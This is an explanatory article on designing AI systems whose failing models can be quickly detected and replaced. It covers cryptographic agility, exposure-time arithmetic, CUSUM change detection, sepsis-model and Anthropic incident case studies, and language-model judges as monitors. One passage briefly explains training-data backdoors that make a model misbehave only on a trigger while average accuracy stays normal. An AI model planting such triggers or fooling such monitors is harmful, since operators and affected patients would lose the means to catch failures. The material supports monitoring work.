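# Algorithmic agility: designing AI systems that can be updated or replaced quickly when they begin to fail

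## What algorithmic agility means

Algorithmic agility is the ability to update or replace the model in a running AI system quickly while keeping the system safe and working. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers expect every cipher to weaken over time and so build systems that let them swap one cipher for another. In AI, the model is updated or replaced when it begins to give wrong or harmful results. The subject covers how people notice the failure, what they replace the model with, how much they test the replacement first, and whether the change leaves anyone better off.

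Algorithmic agility has no settled definition in AI, though two formulations come close to it. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues at IBM Japan (2025) define "GenAI Model-agility" as an application's readiness to adapt to foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other firms build products) from different providers and in different versions. Their definition does not require the old model to have failed. Their typical case is a chatbot team that wants the newest model because it expects better answers, and they study the loss of quality that switching can cause. They knew of no established framework or tool for switching between models.

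The other formulation, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centres on failure. Item MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. *Manage*, a chapter of NIST's accompanying playbook, uses "supersede" to mean bypass. It gives examples of when to act, such as when a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance or when nobody can mitigate an impending risk in time. It also recommends backup systems, thresholds that trigger a bypass, and criteria for putting a repaired component back into service. MANAGE 2.4 does not specify how quickly to act, although another item, MEASURE 2.6, includes response times for AI system failures among its safety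 metrics. The framework is voluntary and separate from legal duties to withdraw a system. NIST is revising it, so this wording may change.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a language model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The model is the trained program that turns an input (here a nurse's note with pulse, temperature and complaint) into an output (an urgency level from 1 to 5). Training sets its weights, the numbers, often billions, that determine how it behaves. The prompt is the written instructions the hospital sends with each note, such as the definitions of the five levels.

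The harness is everything around the model that makes it useful. It includes the prompt, the connection to patient records, the tools the model may call, its memory and permissions, and the routing that sends a level-1 case to a doctor's pager. Some engineers use the word more narrowly. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), which describes an AI agent that plays through video games and reports bugs, uses "harness" to mean the ready-made agent program that drives the model.

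When the model goes wrong, the hospital can roll it back or switch to a fallback. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, such as last month's weights with last month's prompt. A fallback is whatever replaces the main model when the hospital withdraws it: an older or simpler model, a fixed scoring rule, the nurses' own judgement, or no triage at all.

### Robustness, redundancy, online learning and shutdown

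Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches the city, and patients who will be gravely ill within a day arrive with mild symptoms. A robust triage model would still rank them correctly. Robustness is a property of the model, and it means the hospital doesn't have to change anything. Agility starts to matter when the model is no longer robust enough, which eventually happens for some inputs.

Redundancy means having more than one of something. If the hospital runs the triage model on two servers, it can keep using the model during a power cut to one, but both copies will misrank the same patients because they have the same weights. A second model of a different kind might rank those patients properly, but that helps only if somebody has arranged for it to take over and knows when it should.

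With online learning, the model adjusts its own weights as new cases come in. It might adapt to the virus without anyone deciding to update it. It might also get worse, for example if the records it learns from contain urgency levels it assigned itself, so that it learns from its own mistakes. NIST includes self-updating systems among those for which an organisation should plan extra risk-management resources. An agile hospital may retrain its model just as often, but a person or a fixed procedure checks each new version before it is used on patients.

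Shutdown is the simplest response. It stops the wrong rankings at once but leaves the nurses with a full waiting room and no ranking. Shutdown counts as agility if the nurses can switch to a paper protocol they have practised with. Otherwise, the hospital has replaced one failure with another. NIST addresses the same concern in the playbook, which calls for protocols that keep disruption small when an organisation takes a system out of operation, temporarily or permanently.

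### Agility in cryptography

The fullest account of how to build systems whose algorithms can be replaced comes from internet security. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, published *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) as RFC 7696. Housley starts from the premise that attacks on an algorithm only get better. Nobody can predict when or by how much, so designers should assume that any algorithm they choose will one day be obsolete. A protocol has agility when its users can move easily from one set of algorithms to a better one.

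To make this possible, every algorithm, or every approved combination of algorithms (a "cipher suite"), has an identifier. When two computers connect, they compare the identifiers they support and choose the best one they share that their policies allow. The standard makes at least one suite mandatory so that any two computers share one, and the standards body revises the mandatory set as algorithms age. Programmers keep each algorithm's code separate so that they can add or remove one without rebuilding the rest of the software. Housley also wants a way to measure how many users have moved to the new algorithm.

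NIST's December 2025 white paper CSWP 39, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), defines crypto agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure "while preserving security and ongoing operations". With "models" in place of "algorithms", this is very nearly the definition of algorithmic agility. The meaning is not quite settled in cryptography either, since the white paper describes agility differently for a computer system, a communication protocol and an enterprise. Housley co-wrote the white paper, so the two documents do not independently support each other.

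Replacing cryptographic algorithms has still been slow in practice. The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 had a 56-bit key, short enough that an attacker could hope to try every possible key. NIST introduced Triple DES as a stopgap in 1999 and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001. It did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years after AES arrived.

Replacing SHA-1 is taking even longer. SHA-1 is a hash function, which means it condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Digital signatures depend on nobody being able to produce two files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers expected finding such a pair to take about 2^80 attempts, but in 2005 researchers showed that it would take fewer. The following year NIST urged US federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. But many protocols used SHA-1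 to establish who was at the other end of a connection, and standards had to keep allowing it in some circumstances so that old and new software could still communicate. As Barker and colleagues recount, attacks grew steadily more practical, and NIST now recommends that everyone finish moving away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

Housley describes the specification and coding of SHA-256, the successor, as straightforward and fairly prompt, yet widespread use took more than five years. No single party could finish the change alone, and each had a reason to let the others go first. Many vendors added SHA-256 to their next release instead of updating the current one, so administrators had to install that release and change the settings. Owners of consumer devices often could not find new firmware, or none existed. Infrastructure providers waited until all of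 their potential clients could use SHA-256.

### Downgrade attacks

Keeping an old algorithm available for compatibility creates the risk of a downgrade attack. Suppose a browser and a server both support a strong cipher and a weak one, which the server's owner keeps for a few customers with old machines. An attacker who controls the network between them intercepts the browser's opening message, which lists the ciphers it supports, and deletes the strong one. The server receives a list containing only the weak cipher and agrees to use it. The attacker then breaks the weak cipher and reads the traffic.

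The remedy is to protect the negotiation itself, so that each side can detect tampering with the lists. Housley warns that a transition without this protection can create new opportunities for downgrade attacks. Barker and colleagues add that the algorithm protecting the negotiation should be at least as strong as any suite the parties may later choose, since a flaw in that algorithm exposes everything that depends on the negotiation.

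A similar thing could happen in the hospital. If engineers leave last year's triage model running because one old ward terminal still needs it, a configuration error or an intruder can send new patients to a model the hospital has already found inadequate. Replacing a model safely depends partly on removing the old one completely.

### The case against agility

Some cryptographers think this flexibility does more harm than good. The best-known example of their view is WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks, which carry private traffic through encrypted tunnels over the public internet. Its designer, Donenfeld (2017), deliberately left out cipher agility. Every WireGuard connection uses the same fixed set of algorithms, so there is nothing to negotiate. He blamed agility for a monumental increase in complexity and pointed to the steady run of vulnerabilities in SSL/TLS, the protocol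 that secures web traffic and lets endpoints negotiate which algorithms to use. He also acknowledged that if someone finds a hole in one of WireGuard's fixed algorithms, every endpoint must update.

*Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations*, a 2026 paper, draws the same contrast between this minimal design and the older protocols IPsec and OpenVPN, which support many cipher suites and leave much open to negotiation. Fixing the cryptography removes only one source of variety, though. The paper also reports that eight WireGuard implementations behave differently enough for a registered peer to narrow down which one its counterpart is running.

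Adam Langley, an engineer known for his work on Google's encryption software, made a milder form of the objection when he advised protocol designers to have one joint and keep it well oiled. If a protocol can be changed in many places, many of them will stop working from disuse, so it is better to confine change to one place and exercise it often.

Defenders of agility concede much of this. Housley devotes a section to the harm of too many choices. People rarely run the code of an unpopular algorithm, so bugs in it go unnoticed, and an algorithm with even moderate uptake is hard to remove because somebody still depends on it. He replies that a single choice only postpones the difficulty. The first Wi-Fi standard included one encryption technique, WEP, and its designers tied many details of the protocol to it. When WEP proved weak, engineers needed a very large effort to specify and deploy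 alternatives, partly because of those ties. James Bottomley, a Linux developer, raised the same objection to WireGuard in 2018. In an exchange preserved in Donenfeld (2018), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, he describes the eventual failure of any choice of cryptography as being as certain as death and taxes.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. WireGuard's users can still replace its cryptography by moving everyone to a new version, which is reasonable where someone can update all the endpoints. Housley's ideal also involves few options, just a primary suite and a secondary one, different enough in design that a single discovery does not break both. Both are in routine use, so operators know that the secondary works. For the hospital, this argues for one triage model in service and one rehearsed fallback, rather than a choice of eight models that nobody has run since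 installation.

### Where the analogy fails

Ciphers are unusually easy to replace, for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI models. A cipher has a fixed interface. AES takes a key and a 128-bit block and returns another 128-bit block, and any two correct implementations return the same one. A new cryptographic algorithm can still strain the systems that use it. Barker and colleagues give a signature size of 2,420 bytes for one of the new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, about six times the size of a comparable signature from RSA, the traditional method. But engineers know the new size in advance and can plan for it.

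Language models share an interface only superficially. Ueno and colleagues describe how a chatbot team changes models. The developers change the address to which the application sends its requests, then make a simple test call to confirm that the new model answers. Up to this point, the process resembles replacing a cipher. The developers then rerun the old test cases, find that prompts written for the old model no longer suit the new one, and begin rewriting them. Ueno and colleagues expect this to take as much work as writing the prompts for a new application. They did not measure the work, but they give a reason it is hard to shorten. A language model does not return exactly the same answer twice, even to the same prompt, so directly comparing old and new outputs is of little use.

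*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes the same coupling at a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, most of which are hosted by outside firms that can retire them on their own schedule. Testing a replacement with the old model's prompt may make a good model look bad, so the engineers have to adapt the prompt before they know whether the model is worth the effort. Switching is harder for teams that have fine-tuned a model, meaning they have trained it further on their own data. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), some of the teams interviewed say that fine-tuning is brittle when the underlying model changes and that they then have to pay for retraining. This may be one reason why 14 of the 20 deployed systems in the paper's case studies use models as vendors supply them.

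*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* describes an agent whose model and harness can each be replaced without much difficulty. The agent could still finish the whole game after its builders changed the harness. This is an easier case than an emergency department, where no goal is as clear as finishing a game and a failed attempt can't be restarted.

Cryptographers also have a formal goal for an algorithm to meet. They measure its strength in bits, which represent the work an attacker must do, and in 2005 they could say precisely how SHA-1 had failed: it provided less than its intended 80 bits of security. Nobody can specify correct triage that precisely. The right urgency for a patient may become clear only hours later, or experienced doctors may disagree about it. Reading the program does not help either. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies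 study of software for the US military, explains that a human auditor cannot judge a large neural network's safety by looking at the billions of trained parameters that determine what it does. The usual reviews of design and code may therefore give little evidence about whether the network is reliable.

Finally, cryptographers have usually studied a cipher's successor for years before anyone needs it. S/MIME, a standard for secure email, introduced AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010, while Triple DES was still in approved use. A new AI model may be only a few weeks old when an operator has to choose it, and it may fail in the same cases as the old one. The National Academies committee notes that an adversarial input, one altered to fool a particular network, often fools other networks for similar tasks, including ones trained on different data. Housley's requirement that the spare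 not break together with the original is therefore hard to meet with models.

AI systems can be easier to replace than cryptographic algorithms in one respect. SHA-1 stayed in use long after it was known to be weak, mostly because many independent parties had to change together. The hospital can send its triage notes to another model within minutes, without anyone else's agreement.

### Exposure time

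How much harm a failure does depends on how long it lasts. Exposure time is the time from the start of a failure until its harm stops, and it has four parts:

exposure time = detection + decision + testing + switching

Detection lasts from the first bad output until someone knows there is a problem. Decision is the time the responsible people take to choose a response. Testing is the time they spend checking the replacement, and switching is the time needed to put it into service. If the failure adds the same number of errors each day, the total number of extra errors is that daily number multiplied by the exposure time in days.

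Suppose the triage model serves a large network of hospitals and makes 10,000 decisions a day. It normally gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 10 a day. After the virus arrives, the rate rises to 1%, or 100 a day, so the failure causes 90 extra errors a day. The network takes 5 days to notice, 1 day to decide and 10 days to test a replacement, and the switch takes ten minutes. The failure therefore lasts about 16 days and causes about 1,440 extra errors, less than one of which is due to the time spent switching.

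| What the network does | Days of exposure to the failing model | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Case as described | 16 | 1,440 |
| Switches in one minute instead of ten | 16 | 1,440 |
| Needs a full day to switch | 17 | 1,530 |
| Notices after 1 day instead of 5 | 12 | 1,080 |
| Tests for 5 days instead of 10 | 11 | 990 |
| Runs a fallback with 0.3% errors while it tests | 6 | 740 |

Once a switch takes minutes, making it faster prevents almost no errors. Quicker detection prevents hundreds, and so does shorter testing, provided that the replacement turns out to be sound. The last row has the fewest errors. In that case, the network has already tested a simpler model that gets 0.3% of decisions wrong, and it switches to that model as soon as it decides to act. It makes 90 extra errors a day for 6 days and then 20 a day for the 10 days of testing. Testing the better replacement takes as long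 as before, but errors affect fewer patients during that time.

The arithmetic rests on some generous assumptions. It counts all errors equally, although sending a heart attack patient to the back of the queue is far worse than rushing someone with a sprained ankle to the front. It also assumes that the error rate jumps on the first day. If the rate rose evenly over the 5 days before anyone noticed, there would be 225 extra errors in that time instead of 450, but a slow rise is also harder to notice, so detection might well take 15 days.

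For SHA-1, by contrast, researchers published the weakness in 2005, NIST gave its advice within about a year, and switching has taken almost all of the time since. So a designer who borrows from cryptography may focus on speeding up switching, which is already the shortest part of exposure time in many AI systems.

### The argument in four premises

The case for building AI systems so that their operators can change the model quickly rests on four premises:

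1. People notice the failure before it has done most of its harm.
2. They can make the switch quickly.
3. A replacement without the same fault is ready.
4. The change does less harm than it prevents.

If all four are true of a failure, an operator who has prepared for it will suffer less than one who has not. Whether the preparation was worthwhile depends on how often such failures occur.

The premises have to hold for the particular failure, and the same hospital can satisfy them in one case but not in another. If the triage model fails because of an update last Tuesday, the hospital can fix it by rolling back to Monday's version, which doesn't have the fault. If the model fails because of the virus, a rollback doesn't help, however fast it is, because Monday's version wasn't trained on any cases of it either and the hospital has no better version to switch to.

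Housley remarks that cryptographic algorithms rarely fail without warning, and cryptographers usually get years of notice from published research. The hospital has no such literature about its model. If the model sends home a patient who then dies elsewhere, the triage team may not find out until weeks later, or may never find out.

Changing an algorithm can itself do harm, as it has in cryptography. After researchers published BEAST, an attack on the way TLS used certain ciphers, many website owners switched from modern algorithms to older and clearly weaker ones. The switch was easy, and it made their sites less secure. Housley adds that in most cases the algorithm is still strong and the flaw lies in how the protocol uses it, so a new algorithm alone is unlikely to stop the attack. The same applies to a fault in the hospital's harness. If the link to the records starts delivering temperatures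 in Fahrenheit to a prompt that expects Celsius, a new model will receive the same wrong numbers.

It is demanding to require all four premises to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true of the next failure, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, however. For example, a hospital that learns its patients' outcomes quickly can both notice a failure sooner and test a replacement faster, because both tasks require that information.

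## Detecting that a model has begun to fail

The case for agility depends first on people noticing a failure before it has done most of its harm. How soon they notice depends largely on what caused it, because different causes show up in different places. An operator who watches only the error rate will find some failures within hours and never find others.

### How failures begin

Many failures come from drift in the inputs. The model receives cases unlike those in its training data, so the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each right answer y for a given input x, p(y|x), stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of a city hospital that takes over rural practices and so acquires a different mix of patients.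 The hospital can detect this change by tracking simple statistics about the inputs, such as the patients' ages or the share of missing blood tests, without knowing whether any prediction was right.

Drift in the right answers is a change in p(y|x), where the same clinical notes now call for a different answer. When psychiatrists created the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder in DSM-5, their diagnostic manual, models that worked from clinical text or diagnostic codes needed updating even if no patient had changed. Input statistics can stay flat during such a change, so the reliable signal is a rise in errors among cases whose right answers someone has checked.

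A fault in the serving software affects the program that runs the model or supplies its inputs, but doesn't change the model's weights. The resulting errors tend to begin right after a deployment and to cluster on certain servers or versions. In a hospital, for example, a routine update to the records system may redefine a variable that the model uses, which would show up as a sudden jump in that variable's average.

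Customers who rent a model over the internet can suffer the same fault without having any record of the deployment that caused it. The supplier changes something without telling them, and the model behaves differently under the same name. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A rollout degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A customer can catch such a change by sending the same test questions every day and comparing the scores.

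The discovery of a new attack changes what attackers know but leaves the model the same. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) distinguishes a model's average performance from its performance in the worst case an adversary could arrange. One of its examples is the backdoor, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its average error rate barely changes. The signs of such an attack are reports from security researchers and odd patterns that recur across inputs, and the first successful attack may already have done its harm by the time they appear.

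Some defects exist long before anyone finds them. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients. It missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Comparing one month with the next will not reveal a defect like this if the model is equally poor in both, so someone has to check the predictions against what happened to the patients.

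### From log to alarm

The hospital network that makes 10,000 triage decisions a day starts its monitoring with a log. For each decision, the software stores the nurse's note, the urgency level, the time, the server, and the versions of the model and the prompt. Engineers also log every change to the system, so they can later see which changes came just before a rise in errors.

Staff cannot check all 10,000 decisions a day, so the software draws a random sample, say 1%. Staff may also review decisions that nurses complained about, but must count these separately because they are wrong far more often than ordinary decisions. A doctor then labels each sampled case by finding out what happened to the patient and recording the urgency level the patient should have been given. If two doctors label some of the same cases, their disagreements show how uncertain the labels are.

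The engineers then compare the error rate with that of a reference period in which the system worked acceptably. The choice of period matters most for slow drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. In every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave 7 more false positives among the 89 without. If the errors increased evenly over the years between, each year added less than one per 100 patients. A hospital that compared each month only with the month before would be very unlikely to notice the change, so the reference period has to stay fixed.

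When the difference passes a set limit, an alarm goes off and someone has to work out the cause, a step called triage. They first check that the labels are correct, then break the errors down by server, version, ward and type of patient. If the extra errors come from one server, they suspect the serving software. If the errors began in every ward on the same afternoon, they look for a change to the prompt or the records link. If the errors are confined to patients with an unfamiliar set of symptoms, they suspect drift.

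Operators need not always wait for an alarm before checking a model. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written largely at the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) call for systems to be revalidated at intervals and after particular events. The letter by Finlayson and colleagues lists many such events for hospitals, including new scanners, new coding systems and new treatments. Staff usually know in advance when these will happen, so they can easily schedule a check.

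### The CUSUM test

The simplest alarm goes off when a single batch of cases contains too many errors. It ignores earlier batches, so a small rise in errors that lasts for weeks may never trigger it. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") test instead carries evidence over from one case to the next. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works.

Suppose a model normally gets 2% of cases wrong and its engineers want to catch a rise to 4%. They keep a running score that starts at zero. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, because the failing model is twice as likely to give one. Each right answer subtracts 0.021, because ln(0.96/0.98) is −0.021. The score never goes below zero. In symbols:

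W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ln[f1(x) / f0(x)])

Here W(n) is the score after case n, and x is what the engineers observed in that case. The probability of x is f0(x) if the model is working normally and f1(x) if it is failing.

At an error rate of 2%, 50 cases include on average one wrong answer and 49 right ones, which together lower the score by about 0.3, so the score stays near zero. At 4%, 25 cases include on average one wrong answer and 24 right ones, which together raise the score by about 0.2. The score keeps rising until it reaches a threshold and sets off the alarm.

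Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose average shifts slightly after the 500th number. A threshold of 2 triggers the alarm 60 observations after the shift, while a threshold of 1 triggers a false alarm at observation 112.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D(f1‖f0)

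The symbol γ stands for the average number of observations between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between failing and normal behaviour, which measures how much evidence of failure an average observation from the failing model provides. For a model with error rate p0 before the failure and p1 after it:

D = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

For rates of 2% and 4%, D is about 0.0079. If the engineers accept one false alarm per million labelled cases, ln(γ) is 13.8, and they need about 1,740 labelled cases to detect the failure. If they label 1% of requests, the system handles about 174,000 requests before they detect it.

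The mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no method that relies only on past observations can beat this delay in the worst case, and that CUSUM achieves it. The formula is still an approximation, and individual delays vary widely around the average.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to the point in a text where a language model begins to invent facts (hallucinate). The 33 measurements on each token (a word or part of a word) together provide about 3.5 units of evidence by the paper's estimate, over 400 times as much as a labelled case in the example above. A detector with access to the true labels would need only about one token to detect the change. These are theoretical limits, but they show why the same test can take a moment in one setting and weeks in another.

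Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. If the engineers accept one false alarm per 10,000 labelled cases, a hundred times as many as before, they still need about 1,160 cases to detect the failure. The size of the failure affects the delay far more. The following table assumes a normal error rate of 2%, one false alarm per million labelled cases, and a test tuned to the failure that occurs.

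| Error rate after the failure | Labelled cases before the alarm | Requests before the alarm, with 1% labelled | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 36,000 | 3,600,000 | 14,400 |
| 3% | 6,240 | 624,000 | 6,200 |
| 4% | 1,740 | 174,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 164 | 16,400 | 1,300 |

The smallest failure in the table causes the most errors before anyone notices it. Halving the rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the time it takes to detect the failure, so the number of extra errors roughly doubles. The first premise is therefore strongest for large, sudden failures and weakest for slight ones in systems with heavy traffic.

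The engineers also have to guess what the failure will look like, since they need f1 to compute the score. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) proves that a wrong guess lengthens the delay. If they tune the test for a rise to 4% and the rate rises only to 3%, the score climbs about a tenth as fast as they planned. If it rises to 2.8%, the score still tends to fall, and only a chance run of errors will set off the alarm. They can run several tests side by side, each tuned to a different failure, but this causes more false alarms.

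### Late and missing labels

The formula gives the number of labelled cases needed, but an operator also has to wait for the labels. In the triage network, detecting the virus's increase in the error rate from 0.1% to 1% takes about 980 labelled cases at one false alarm per million. The network must therefore label nearly 200 decisions a day to detect the increase within the 5 days assumed in the exposure-time example. If doctors can judge a triage decision only a week after the visit, detection takes 12 days, and labelling more decisions a day would not shorten that week.

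Other labels never arrive or are wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the successor to Epic's original model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They identified sepsis by an automatic rule whose requirements include an order for a culture and doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as a patient without it, although an alert would have helped that patient most. An alert can also make itself look correct, because a doctor who sees it may order a culture and antibiotics, which brings the patient closer to meeting the rule. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that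 the effect was small.

Without labels, a hospital can still track its input statistics, the share of patients at each urgency level, and how often nurses overrule the model. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of predicting an outcome. A growing share of indeterminate cases would be a sign that a hospital's patients or data had changed. It would not show that the remaining predictions had become worse, and the share might not rise if the right answers changed for familiar-looking patients.

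### The sepsis alert of 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from Epic's original sepsis model because nurses reported that there were too many.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

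Finlayson and colleagues attribute the surge to drift. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the alerts became spurious. The count supports that explanation less than it may seem to, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The letter and the count are also not independent, since Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both. The hospital still had reason to act, because even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward, and the hospital's procedures for treating bacterial sepsis did not necessarily suit Covid-19.

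An automatic alarm might have caught the problem about a week sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the weekly share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months. It reached 11% in the second week of the pandemic, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A limit of 12%, chosen with hindsight, would have set off an alarm in the third week, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. The nurses were almost as quick, but they could report only the alerts they received, not the ones the model should have raised and didn't. This helps to explain how a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases could stay in use for years.

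The hospital later resumed using the model. All four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, were using the original model for alerts when they installed its successor.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how user complaints also led the company to three faults in the software that runs its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some short requests to servers meant for very long ones, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model.

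Two more faults followed deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other involved the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and could stop the model from considering the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

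Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. These checks failed to catch the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. Symptoms and their frequency varied by platform, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

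The routing error would have been hard to detect with CUSUM in its early stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal error rate was 2% and that misrouting spoiled half of the affected answers. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall error rate would have risen to 2.4%, and detection would have taken about 36,000 labelled cases. At 16%, the error rate would have risen to 10%, and 164 cases would have been enough. A customer who sent 100 separate test questions in early August would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the whole period had at least one message misrouted. Once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users were harmed more than others.

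Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September. Extending the fix across its own platform and Google's cloud took until 16 September, and across Amazon's until 18 September. Detection took the largest part of the exposure time, though in this case switching was not quick either. Anthropic told customers on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live system.

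Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes that caused faults in the programming tool's harness. The most instructive was an attempt to speed up sessions idle for more than an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and the engineers could not reproduce it at first. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle and then resumed, so a test that always starts a fresh session would miss it. People who monitor agents need to sample whole sessions, including long and interrupted ones, because a single reply may look reasonable.

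Another of the three changes was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

### Language models as judges

A second language model can grade far more outputs than people can, so it can reveal a failure much sooner even though it makes mistakes. Suppose this judge flags 90% of wrong answers but also 5% of right ones. When the true error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged answers rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%. CUSUM then needs about 6,400 graded cases to detect the change, compared with 1,740 if the grading were perfect. But the judge can grade every request, so the alarm comes after about 6,400 requests, whereas people who label 1% of requests need 174,000.

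That advantage lasts only while the judge's error rates stay constant. If a supplier's update makes it flag 7% of right answers instead of 5%, the share of flagged answers rises to 8.7%, which looks just like a failure of the main model. The judge may also lack the same information as the main model. If neither was trained on data about the new virus, the judge would approve the same wrong urgency levels, and the flagged share would hardly change. Operators therefore still need people to label a small random sample, from which they can estimate both of the judge's error rates and notice when either changes.

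A small piece of evidence from Anthropic shows that a verdict can depend on which model gives it. After finding the bug that deleted old reasoning, Anthropic's engineers ran the company's automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug cannot establish either model's error rate, and reviewing code is a different task from grading live answers, but an operator who had measured the older reviewer's reliability would still have had to measure it again for the newer one.

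### Thresholds and false alarms

An alarm shortens exposure time only if people know what to do when it goes off. The triage network can decide this in advance by assigning different actions to two thresholds on the same CUSUM score. At a score of 9.2, an engineer and a doctor investigate. At 13.8, the network switches to its fallback without further discussion. With 200 labelled cases a day, the lower threshold gives a false alarm about every 50 days and detects the virus failure in a little over 3 days. The higher threshold gives a false alarm about every 14 years and takes 5 days to detect the failure.

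Switching at the lower threshold would save more than a day and a half each time the model really failed, but false alarms would add errors. The network's fallback gets 0.3% of decisions wrong, against 0.1% for a healthy main model, so each day of unnecessary use adds 20 errors. If staff need two days to recognise a false alarm, seven false alarms a year cause nearly 300 extra errors. Catching a real failure earlier would prevent about 115. Early switching would therefore reduce total errors only if the model failed in this way three or more times a year. If the fallback were almost as good as the main model, false alarms would add fewer errors, and early switching could be worthwhile with fewer real failures.

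False alarms also become more frequent as an operator monitors more things. If the network runs 50 independent tests and each raises one false alarm every 1,000 days, staff will face one about every 20 days.

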